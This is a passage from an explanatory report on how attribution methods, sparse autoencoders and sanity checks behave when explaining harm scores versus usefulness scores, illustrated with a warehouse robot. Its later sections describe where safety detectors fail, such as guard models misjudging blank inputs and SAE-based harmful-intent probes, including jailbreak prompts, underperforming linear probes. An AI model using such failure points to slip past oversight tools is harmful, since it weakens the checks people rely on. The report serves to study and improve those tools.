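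$$h=1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

With both hazards present, the score is 1. The gradient for $a$ is $1-b$, which is zero, and the gradient for $b$ is also zero. Removing the person leaves the pallets, so the score stays at 1 and the removal value is zero too. An operator using either method would conclude that neither hazard mattered. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake, but an image has too many combinations of regions to try them all.

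The Shapley formula gives each hazard 0.5, because a hazard adds 1 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Integrated gradients also gives each hazard 0.5, which is the integral of the gradient, $1-\alpha$, from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$.

| Score | Gradient × input | Removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum (8) | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
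| Both conditions needed (0.99995) | 0.0009 each | 1.0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Either hazard enough (1) | 0 each | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

The last two columns match here partly because the inputs in the two harm scores are symmetric. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the two methods differ. The score is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input that is 1, because it alone limits the score, while Shapley values assign 0.5 to each input. The researchers consider it "somewhat subjective" which answer is better.

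### The same shapes in a usefulness score

Suppose a trip is useful only if the robot is carrying the right bin ($a=1$) and the packing station is open ($b=1$), so that $u=\sigma(20(ab-0.5))$. The attributions are the same as for the first harm score, with gradients of 0.0009, removals of 1.0, and shares of 0.5 from the other two methods. If either of two packing stations can take the bin, usefulness is $1-(1-a)(1-b)$, where $a$ and $b$ now indicate whether each station is open. With both open, all gradients and single removals are zero. The methods fail in the same way as they did for harm because the functions are the same. Scoring safety as $1-h$ doesn't help, since it only flips the sign of each attribution.

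Harm scores could still be harder to explain on average if they have these shapes more often, and there is some reason to suspect they do. A critic that outputs a probability of failure can't go above 1, while a total of future rewards usually has no such ceiling. Under the labelling rule in Safe RLHF, an answer with two kinds of harm is still unsafe if one is removed. But the score from the cost model trained on those labels has no upper limit, and it may be higher for two harms than for one. Usefulness scores can have a ceiling too, like the helpfulness score between 0 and 1 used in training GPT-5.

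The strength of a signal can affect the quality of an attribution as much as the shape of the score can. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, trained classifiers on artificial data whose two classes had no meaning. Each example was a noisy series of 150 time steps with a pattern hidden somewhere in it, and the pattern was twice as tall or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. They checked whether gradients, integrated gradients and removal correctly located the pattern. On average, the methods did better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. If a person at the far end of an aisle covers fewer pixels than the open floor, the explanation of the danger rating could be worse for the same reason.

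### Choosing a baseline

All the shares so far use a baseline of zero. A different baseline changes what the situation is compared with, which can change the shares. For example, one score needs both a person and full speed. If the baseline is the same aisle without the person but with the robot still at full speed, the person receives the whole 1.0 and the speed receives nothing, because it is the same in both situations. If the baseline keeps the person but stops the robot, the speed receives the whole 1.0.

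Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For a refused loan, they suggest a baseline that leaves the applicant's age as it is, so the explanation includes only things the applicant could change. By the same reasoning, an operator who can slow the robot down but can't keep people out of the aisle should choose the baseline that leaves the person in the aisle.

Sundararajan and colleagues generally recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has a score near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects. It may be hard to find one input that meets this condition for both of the robot's scores. Suppose an empty aisle scores 0.01 for harm and 8.5 for usefulness, and the same aisle with a person in it scores 0.30 and 8. If the empty aisle is the baseline, the attributions for harm add up to 0.29, nearly the whole score. The attributions for usefulness add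 up to −0.5 and explain only why the score is slightly lower than the empty aisle's. The operator would still not know why the usefulness score is as high as 8, even though the tool and the critic are both working correctly.

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which studies simple neural networks called multilayer perceptrons, argues for tying the baseline to a reference value of the output, particularly when a decision depends on a specific value. For a shield that limits expected harm to 0.10, that limit can be the reference value. With a baseline that scores 0.10, the shortcut's attributions would add up to 0.20, the amount by which its expected harm exceeds the limit. The cost model in Safe RLHF has a natural reference value at zero. For the reward model, the user must pick one, such as the score of a rival answer.

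Blanking an input by setting it to zero is common, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. In Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated navigation tasks, agents generally detect both hazards and goals through lidar readings, according to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a sensor outputs zero when nothing is nearby, blanking the hazard or goal readings removes the hazards or the goal. If a sensor outputs distance, zero means contact, so blanking the hazard readings simulates a collision and blanking the goal readings simulates an arrival.

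Some Shapley methods avoid a fixed baseline by averaging the score over training examples that match the inputs already in the subset. This can mislead an operator who wants to know whether the robot reacts to the person or to the yellow tape. Suppose half the training scenes contain both a person and tape, the other half contain neither, and the harm score is 1 if a person is present and 0 if not. The average score is 0.5 across all scenes but 1 among scenes with tape, because the tape never appears without a person. The formula therefore gives 0.25 to the person and 0.25 to the tape, even though the score doesn't depend on the tape. With an empty aisle as the baseline, the person would receive 1 and the tape 0.

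Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model that predicts diabetes progression. Seven of its ten inputs had no effect on the prediction, yet this kind of Shapley value gave them non-zero attributions. Attributions for usefulness scores are just as prone to this problem.

### When a blank input looks safe

Removal and Shapley values both require running the model on inputs with parts missing, and these inputs may be unlike anything in its training data. This can systematically shift the model's predictions, an effect known as missingness bias. In the main example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), an image classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible.

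They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs:

$$D=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class $c$ and $p_c$ is the share of complete inputs. If the model calls 50% of complete scans healthy but 80% of masked ones, $D$ is about 0.19. If the shares don't change, it is zero.

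A shift like this adds false causes to an explanation. Suppose the robot's danger rating for an aisle falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the operator covers an irrelevant shelf with a black square, only because the critic responds to dark squares as it does to empty space. The removal formula then attributes 0.4 of the danger to the shelf. In an aisle rated 0.05, the same square can lower the rating by at most 0.05. Explanations of high danger ratings would therefore contain more false causes than explanations of low ones.

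Whether a blank looks safe depends on what the model has learned to associate with it. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested guard models, which are language models that classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Many of these models confidently classified an input as safe when it was only a space. After an unsafe prompt, however, the models tended to classify a blank answer as unsafe. An operator who deletes words from an answer could therefore see the harm rating rise or fall, depending on the prompt that remains.

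Covering part of the input can shift a usefulness score too. If the robot's reward critic treats a black square as clear floor, covering a box with one will raise the speed rating. If it treats the square as an obstacle, covering a patch of clear floor will lower the rating. Running both critics on a completely blank input takes little compute and shows how each one treats a blank, although the guard models show that this may change when only part of the input is blank.

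An explanation can also seem to show that nothing mattered when the value used to blank out parts of the input itself favors the predicted class. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) replaced the time steps that attribution methods ranked most important with zeros, averages, random noise and other values. On a dataset called FordB, one of their classifiers changed its predictions considerably for many examples of class 1 but hardly at all for class 0, whichever replacement they used. They suggest that classifiers associate certain fill-in values with one class, so blanking part of an example from that class only adds evidence for it. If a danger critic treats blanks as safe, no removal will change a "safe" verdict much, and the operator can't tell which parts of the scene supported it.

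The later experiment with artificial patterns suggests that removal can mislead about which class has the better explanations. When Baer and colleagues blanked the highlighted time steps and measured the effect on the prediction, class 0 scored better in six of the eight datasets. But class 1's attributions matched the known positions of the patterns better in seven.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They leave the model unchanged and train a linear adjustment of its outputs, so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. With two classes, the adjustment has only six parameters. Across medical images, text and tables, it often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole model. On the brain scans, it also helped two popular removal-based methods, LIME and SHAP, find features sufficient for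 the model's prediction.

A weakness of the correction is that its target is the prediction for the complete scan even when the mask covers the tumor. The correction could therefore reduce the bias by making "tumor" predictions more frequent for all heavily masked scans, without improving judgments of the part that is still visible.

### Safety critics that overestimate danger

Some safety critics have a bias that their designers put there on purpose. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key reason why agents violate safety limits during training. A critic that errs on the high side protects against this. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train one by minimizing

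$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q_C(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $Q_C$ is the estimated probability of failure, $y$ is the usual training target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bias. The first average is over actions in the stored data $\mathcal D$, and the second is over actions the current policy $\pi$ would choose in the same states. Minimizing the expression lowers the estimate for the stored actions and raises it for the policy's actions. In simulated robot tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods.

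For estimates stored in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q_C(s,a)=y+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\Big),$$

where $\beta$ is how often the action occurs in the data for that state. With $\alpha=0.2$, an action that the policy chooses 60% of the time and that makes up 20% of the data gains 0.4. An action with shares of 20% and 40% loses 0.1. The bias therefore varies from action to action. This matters for gradients, because adding the same amount to every estimate would leave them all unchanged.

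A ceiling on the output would also distort them. Suppose the true probability of failure at three points on the way to a loading ramp is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the critic adds 0.4 everywhere but can't go above 1, its estimates are 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The estimate then rises by only 0.1 over the last stretch before the ramp, instead of 0.4, so the gradient shrinks where failure is most likely.

In *Safe But Not Sorry* (AAMAS 2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argued that conservative critics often inflate or flatten their cost estimates in this way, which weakens the gradients that train the policy. Their alternative concentrates the upward bias on actions that look costly and that the critic is uncertain about. In CarGoal2, a simulated driving task, they compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true one. The mean squared error of the gradients was 1.95 for the conservative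 critic, 0.58 for a standard safety critic and 0.10 for their own.

The conservative critic nevertheless came closest to the true contrast between safe and unsafe areas, with an error of 0.04, against 0.09 for the standard critic and 0.08 for the paper's own critic. Its agent also did slightly better than the standard critic's on this task, with a higher average reward (8.65 against 7.54) and a lower average cost (5.28 against 5.65), although both varied a lot, so poor gradients evidently did not ruin the policy. The gradient error of 1.95 does not by itself show that the gradients were weak, because a large error can also mean that they are too steep or point the wrong way.

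A critic with poor gradients for training would plausibly also produce poor gradient maps, but Bethell and colleagues did not test any attribution method, so this is an inference. The gradients also differ, since a policy learns from how the predicted cost changes with the action, while a saliency map depends on how that cost changes with the sensor readings. Integrated gradients could partly compensate for a flat region by starting from a baseline outside it, but they would still explain the inflated estimate rather than the true danger.

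Not every harm score has this problem. Zhang and Guo add a term to their safety critic's training meant to prevent overestimation of risk. A reward critic could also have flattened gradients if it were trained with conservative Q-learning, which deliberately biases reward estimates downward. Bharadhwaj and colleagues built their safety critic by reversing a sign in that method.

### What SafeRL-Lite explains

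An explanation tool can also be applied to the wrong score, as in *SafeRL-Lite* (Mishra, Phung and colleagues, 2025), a software library for safe and explainable reinforcement learning. The library combines safety rules with two explanation modules, one for approximate Shapley values and one for gradients. Both modules explain $Q(s,a)$, the agent's estimate of future reward for an action. The library has no learned safety critic. At each step, a wrapper around the simulated environment checks rules that the user wrote by hand. If the user chooses to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, the modules explain a mixture of usefulness and harm.

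The library's demonstration uses CartPole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The only safety rule penalizes the agent when the cart's speed exceeds 0.5. The average Shapley values were 0.416 for the pole's angle, 0.312 for its velocity, 0.192 for the cart's velocity and 0.065 for the cart's position. The safety rule depends only on the cart's velocity, so an auditor who took these values as an explanation of safety would wrongly conclude that the pole's angle matters most. Even the 0.192 can't be assigned to safety alone, because the agent also needs to control the cart to balance the pole.

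The gradient module would not work on the rule itself. At a speed of 0.8 the cart violates the rule, and a tiny change in speed doesn't change that, so the gradient is zero. Setting the speed to zero removes the violation, which correctly attributes it to speed. To explain learned estimates of both harm and usefulness, a user of SafeRL-Lite would have to train a second network on the violations alone and run the same modules on both networks.

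## When harms are rare

Harm scores often predict rare events, such as the warehouse robot's collisions, while usefulness scores mostly predict routine ones. This imbalance can make explanations of danger worse even when the explanation tool works as intended. It affects which cases an operator asks about, how much the training data determine what a model relies on, and which features a sparse autoencoder learns.

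### Most alarms are false

Suppose the robot takes a million actions, of which 0.1% are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real. If $p$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of harmful actions that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

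$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

| Base rate | True alarms per million actions | False alarms per million actions | Alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.005% | about 50 | about 10,000 | 0.5% |

The top row could describe an everyday usefulness judgement, such as whether one route is faster than another. The bottom row has the base rate of 50 collisions in a million trips.

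Operators mostly ask about alarms, because alarms stop the robot. At a base rate of 0.1%, 91 of every 100 explanations they read will concern an action that was not dangerous. A faithful explanation of a false alarm gives the cause of an error. Suppose yellow tape sets off half of the false alarms, and a person sets off every true one. Tape then accounts for 4,995 of the 10,980 alarms (45%) and people for 990 (9%). An auditor who tallied the explanations would correctly find that tape is the main cause of alarms, but it would be a mistake to infer that the detector mostly fails to respond to people.

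False alarms can also bias a comparison between the two scores. Someone who sees the map for a false alarm finds the tape highlighted and no hazard, and will probably call the map a bad explanation even though it is accurate. Explanations of the speed rating mostly concern correct ratings, so they look sensible. People would therefore rate the danger maps lower even if the tool were equally faithful to both critics. An auditor can reduce this effect by picking equal numbers of correct and incorrect ratings for each score.

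Ratings of "safe", by contrast, are so rarely wrong that the errors are hard to find. The detector passes 989,020 actions, and only 10 of them are harmful. Someone who samples explanations of "safe" ratings at random would have to read about 99,000 to expect to find one missed harm.

The arithmetic is the same for a rare benefit. If one action in a thousand opens up a much faster route, about 91% of the opportunities reported by a detector with the same error rates will be false. But engineers can accept missing some opportunities, so they can set a stricter threshold. It might catch 70% of the opportunities and wrongly flag 0.05% of the other actions. In a million actions, that gives 700 true reports and about 500 false ones, so 58% would be real. Few engineers would accept a collision detector that missed 300 of 1,000 collisions. Because missing a harm is so serious, people choose thresholds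 that produce more false alarms.

### Too few examples to identify the cause

Rare events also leave a model with little evidence about what causes them. Suppose 10,000 of the robot's training trips passed a person standing near yellow tape, and 50 of these ended in a collision, a rate of 0.5%. Another 200 trips passed tape with nobody there, and none ended in a collision. These 200 trips are only weak evidence that tape alone is less dangerous. If it were just as dangerous, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no collisions, since $0.995^{200}\approx 0.37$. If the collision rate were 50% instead, ten trips past tape alone without a collision would be strong evidence, since $0.5^{10}\approx 0.001$.

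A critic can therefore fit the data about equally well by responding to the person, the tape or both. Random choices in training, such as the network's initial weights, may affect which of these it learns. An operator who retrained the critic might get a different explanation of the same danger rating, even if each explanation was faithful to the critic it described.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that this conflict has no complete solution. If two features are so closely related that equally good models can rank their importance in opposite orders, no ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable when someone retrains it. A ranking that stays the same for every model must contradict at least one of them.

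They also tested what happens when one class is rare. Their artificial data had ten features in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8 between features in the same group, which makes 20 correlated pairs. For each class ratio, they used 30 models and measured each pair's flip rate, the share of model pairs that disagreed about which of the two features was more important. With equal classes, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable. At a ratio of 1:3, 19 were unstable, and at ratios from 1:5 to 1:20, all 20 were.

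The highest flip rate rose only from 0.480 to 0.517 because 0.517 is the maximum for 30 models. It occurs when they split 15 to 15, which gives 225 disagreements among 435 pairs of models. A rate of 0.480 corresponds to a split of 19 to 11. The worst pair was already nearly as unstable as possible with balanced classes, and the imbalance made previously stable pairs unstable too. The test can't show how much instability increases for very rare events, since even a ratio of 1:20 means a base rate of nearly 5% and every pair was already unstable at 1:5.

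Caraker and colleagues attribute the instability to a rare class giving too little information to determine the model. A related experiment on similar data supports this explanation, since removing 10% of the values at random raised the number of unstable pairs from 12 to 20. Neither experiment involved harm, so a reward as rare as the minority class should give equally unstable rankings.

The attribution tool contributes little to this instability. In a test with 435 pairs of features, 11% of the pairs were unstable across repeated runs of an approximate Shapley calculation, while 87% were unstable across 20 separately trained neural networks. An auditor who sees an unstable explanation of danger can run the same check by repeating the calculation on one critic, then retraining the critic.

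Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of many models. Suppose the true gap in importance between two features is half as large as the typical variation between models. A single model will put the two in the wrong order 31% of the time, and an average over 11 models only about 5% of the time. Interchangeable features come out tied. Averaging is a good way to learn what the data support, but the robot runs only one critic. If that critic relies on the tape, an average over 11 critics could hide it.

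Frost is a real example of a rare harm. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on weather data from Poland to predict frost by day and municipality. Only about 1% of cases were frost. They point out that a model could be 99% accurate on such data by always predicting no frost, so high accuracy is no reason to trust its explanations.

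Their own network did better than that because they gave frost extra weight in training. On new data, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 1.00 for frost-free cases and 0.51 for frost. If it missed as many frosts as it wrongly predicted, about half of its frost alarms were false.

To test the explanations, Vascotto and colleagues changed each case slightly, either by adding random noise or by moving it towards similar real cases. They then explained the changed case and calculated the rank correlation between the two explanations. With integrated gradients, the choice of method mattered more for frost cases than for frost-free ones, and random noise made the explanations look less stable. Noise can produce combinations of readings that never occur in real weather, and a network trained on few frosts may respond erratically to them.

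With realistic changes, the average correlation for frost cases was 98% for DeepLIFT, 89% for integrated gradients and 77% for layer-wise relevance propagation. All three methods work backwards through the network from its output. An auditor could therefore find the explanations of this rare event stable or unstable depending on the method. The scores also somewhat overstate stability, because Vascotto and colleagues discarded every case where the change altered the network's prediction. Even a perfectly stable explanation can be an explanation of a false frost alarm.

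The network learned only from labels of 0 and 1, so weather that helped crops would presumably give similar results if it were equally rare and hard to predict.

### Rare features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can explain a score in terms of a feature only if the feature is in its dictionary. In the version that Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe in *Decoding Dark Matter*, training minimizes

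$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\mu\sum_i f_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the model's activation, $\hat x$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, $f_i(x)\ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The first term is the reconstruction error.

Suppose training covers 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A feature that fires once per million tokens fires 500 times, while one that fires once per thousand fires 500,000 times. If each removes one unit of error per firing, the common feature removes a thousand times as much error in total. The dictionary has room for a fixed number of features, so training favors the common one unless the rare one removes a thousand times as much error each time it fires. Training doesn't account for how much a feature matters for safety, so a feature for making a nerve agent could lose its place to one for recipe ingredients.

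Even when an SAE has room for every feature, rare features take longer to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a feature that fires on a share $\rho$ of inputs and doesn't overlap with others. Under ordinary gradient descent, the error in its learned direction shrinks as $e^{-\eta\rho t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. By the time the error for a feature that fires on one input in a thousand has fallen by 90%, the error for one that fires on one in a million has fallen by about 0.2%. Many SAEs train with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. In a simplified analysis, Adam only reduces this disadvantage. If the most common feature is a thousand times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest direction still takes at least about 32 times as long to learn as the fastest.

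Experiments support this account. In the synthetic tests of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. For real language models, Muhamed and colleagues cite an SAE that had features for some San Francisco neighborhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. They also cite an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once per billion tokens may take a billion features. A larger dictionary helps with rarer concepts, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that larger SAEs mostly have trouble reconstructing the same passages as smaller ones.

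Rarity doesn't make every SAE problem worse. One common fault is absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate on some words because a more specific feature activates instead. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce absorption, compared features for the 26 letters and found that it was no worse for rare letters. Q, J and X had rates below 0.1, and the rank correlation between frequency and absorption was slightly positive (0.40, p = 0.041). Words starting with Q are still far more common than most dangerous requests, so the result may not extend to very rare features.

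Muhamed and colleagues address this by training an SAE on text about the rare subject. For physics, they began with a sample of 9,200 tokens, used it to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of related text from a general collection, and continued training an existing SAE on that text. They then counted how many of the rare words in physics papers were among the ten words that at least one feature promotes most strongly. The specialized SAE covered a much larger share of these rare words than an SAE trained further on general text.

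They repeated the experiment with toxic text and got similar results. This is useful evidence about harm because the same SAE method failed on rare physics terms and rare toxic ones, and the same remedy helped with both. This suggests that rarity caused the failures, but the experiment measured which words the features covered and did not explain any harm or usefulness score.

A further change to the training puts more weight on the worst-reconstructed examples. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$, it replaces the average loss with

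$$\frac1t\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{tL_i}\Big).$$

With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2, while this formula gives 4.3 at $t=2$. As $t$ grows, the result approaches the largest loss, so training puts more weight on the one badly reconstructed example. In a small test, training with this formula lowered the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. The features also fired more broadly, which the researchers say improves detection but gives less precise control.

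Muhamed and colleagues also applied a specialized SAE to a classifier that was supposed to tell professors from nurses but had learned to rely on gender. Removing gender-related features raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 24.4% to 76.0% with the general SAE and to 88.5% with the specialized one. After retraining the classifier, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so the specialized SAE outperformed the general one mainly when the classifier was not retrained.

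This remedy needs example texts, so an auditor must already know which harm to look for. BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues, needs no such examples. It rescales the learning updates so that, under the assumptions of their theorem, it learns rare and common features at the same rate. On synthetic data with 16,384 known features, it detected the rarest quarter better than all the SAEs in the comparison. On activations from a real language model, classifiers that used one BeFOND feature were right 78.9% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the best SAE with the same amount of training data. That test covered ordinary concepts, so it is still unknown whether BeFOND finds rare harms in real models.

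Harm is also more common in text than in a warehouse. Books and news reports often describe violence and crime, so an SAE may well learn general features for them. It is most likely to lack features for unusual kinds of harm and unusual kinds of usefulness, such as an obscure theorem that makes a proof work.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help with a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts. They trained classifiers for this task on the activations of a language model, Gemma 2 9B. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and harmless requests that were not used in training.

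An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the final test. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the final test. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

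Rarity does not seem to be the main reason. Both kinds of classifier learned from the same 4,046 examples, so the SAE classifiers had just as many harmful prompts to learn from. The SAE's own training data might have included too few such prompts, but the results did not change significantly when Smith and colleagues added the prompts from the probe experiment to its chat training. Their measurements were noisy, so the added prompts may still have helped slightly.

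They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the original probe's on ordinary test prompts but 0.048 lower on the final test, so the reconstruction had lost information about harm that the model contained. To explain the poor results, they suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may lack some necessary features or represent misleading clues just as well as real ones.

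The base-rate problem would affect even the linear probe. If 1,000 of a million prompts are harmful, an AUROC of 0.999 means that, on average, a harmful prompt scores lower than about 1,000 harmless ones.

Smith and colleagues did not run the same test on a judgement of usefulness, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 tasks, such as recognizing basketball players' names or front-page headlines. When both used only the last token, the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of the tasks. They won on 19.6% when they could use every token, but only 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could too. The weakness that DeepMind found for harmful intent therefore also affects harmless concepts.

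The same study varied the positive class from 5% to 95% of the examples. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods did not noticeably improve the results at any of the 19 ratios. The range covers both rare harms and rare benefits, although serious accidents are far rarer than 5%. The study also shows how a feature that detects a harmless concept can fail in new conditions. One SAE feature recognized English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French.

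Researchers disagree about what such results mean for SAEs. In an exchange about the DeepMind post, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task. In his view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they use only a few understandable concepts, and provides little evidence about whether SAEs find the right concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that such a large gap still suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the SAEs were poor or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

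A commenter in the same discussion noted that a model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one people used to label the prompts. A linear probe learns the labelers' concept because it is trained on their labels, while an SAE might find the model's. The commenter proposed testing this by predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. An operator who wants to know why the robot rated an aisle dangerous also needs the robot's concept, even if it includes yellow tape.

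Marks added that a probe used only as a classifier is not really an interpretability method. DeepMind's result is a good reason to use probes for detecting harm, but it does not show which tool best explains a harm score.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) distinguish instead between known and unknown concepts. They argue that SAEs have mostly failed at tasks where the researcher names the concept in advance, despite some newer successes, and have done better at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni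 and colleagues used SAEs to find similar flaws in other datasets, but could also find them with ordinary classifiers.

The robot's yellow tape is a clue of this kind, and rarity matters most in this sort of search. Someone who already suspects the tape can collect pictures of it and train a probe, but anyone else has to read through the SAE's features and hope that one of them represents tape. If that feature is poor, the usual quality scores are little help in detecting it. Researchers often rate an SAE by having a language model describe each feature, then checking how well the description predicts when the feature fires. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting these ratings by how often each feature fires, because a feature that nobody can interpret does more damage if it is common. A feature that fires once per million tokens then counts one hundred-thousandth as much as one that fires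 on every tenth token, so an SAE could score well even if the description of its only feature for a rare harm were completely wrong.

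## Checking an explanation and comparing the two scores fairly

A map explaining the warehouse robot's danger rating can look right and still be wrong. An operator can check it by changing the critic to see whether the map changes, or by changing the scene to see whether the rating changes. Researchers mostly use such checks to compare explanation methods. The same checks can compare a harm score with a usefulness score, but only if the two scores are alike in most other ways.

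### Randomize the weights

The quickest check is to replace the critic's weights with random numbers and explain the same scene again. A random critic has learned nothing about people or tape, so its map should differ from the trained critic's. If both maps highlight the person, the method probably responds to the picture rather than to what the critic learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps at each step. Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which finds important regions from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output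 of an edge detector, an image filter with no trained model.

In the integrated gradients map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the rank correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed this. On a danger map, the sign shows whether part of the input raises or lowers the rating, so an auditor should compare signed values.

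Some recent methods also do badly on this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from a method called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the weights in a network's last three feed-forward layers were randomized.

### Randomize the training labels

The second check is to shuffle the training labels, train a new critic on them, and explain its scores for the same inputs. In the shuffled data, collisions are unrelated to people in the aisle. If the new critic's map still looks like the old one, the map does not depend on what causes collisions.

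Adebayo and colleagues trained each network on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them, which it could only do by memorizing them. On new images, it did no better than guessing. For a network trained this way on handwritten digits, Guided BackProp still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The maps from integrated gradients also kept the shape of the digit, although many values changed sign.

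Rare harms make this test harder to run properly. If a share $p$ of the labels is positive, shuffling changes $2p(1-p)$ of the labels on average, which is half of them when $p$ is 50% but only about 2% when $p$ is 1%. At 1%, a critic could meet the 95% threshold by always predicting "no collision", and the auditor would then be comparing the real critic with one that had learned nothing. It is better to require the network to reproduce most of the shuffled collisions. A critic for an equally rare benefit needs the same adjustment.

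### Objections to the randomization tests

The outcome of the weight test depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the answer. The two maps then look alike, and both are correct.

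Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something a random network would not single out. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes an extra shape. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another task, each picture combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In the examples they show, Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object, and its maps clearly differed from a random network's. Plain gradients did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but conclude that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones.

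An aisle containing only a person would therefore be a poor test scene for the robot. The scene should also contain tape, pallets and the bin the robot has to fetch.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that the weight test can also reward noise. Two maps of pure noise are uncorrelated, so they score very well on a test that looks for change. Suppose the meaningful part of a map still has a correlation of 0.6 with the original after the top layers are randomized. If unrelated noise makes up half of each map's variance, the correlation falls to 0.3, and the noisier method appears to depend more on the model. A noisy danger map could therefore score better than a clean speed map.

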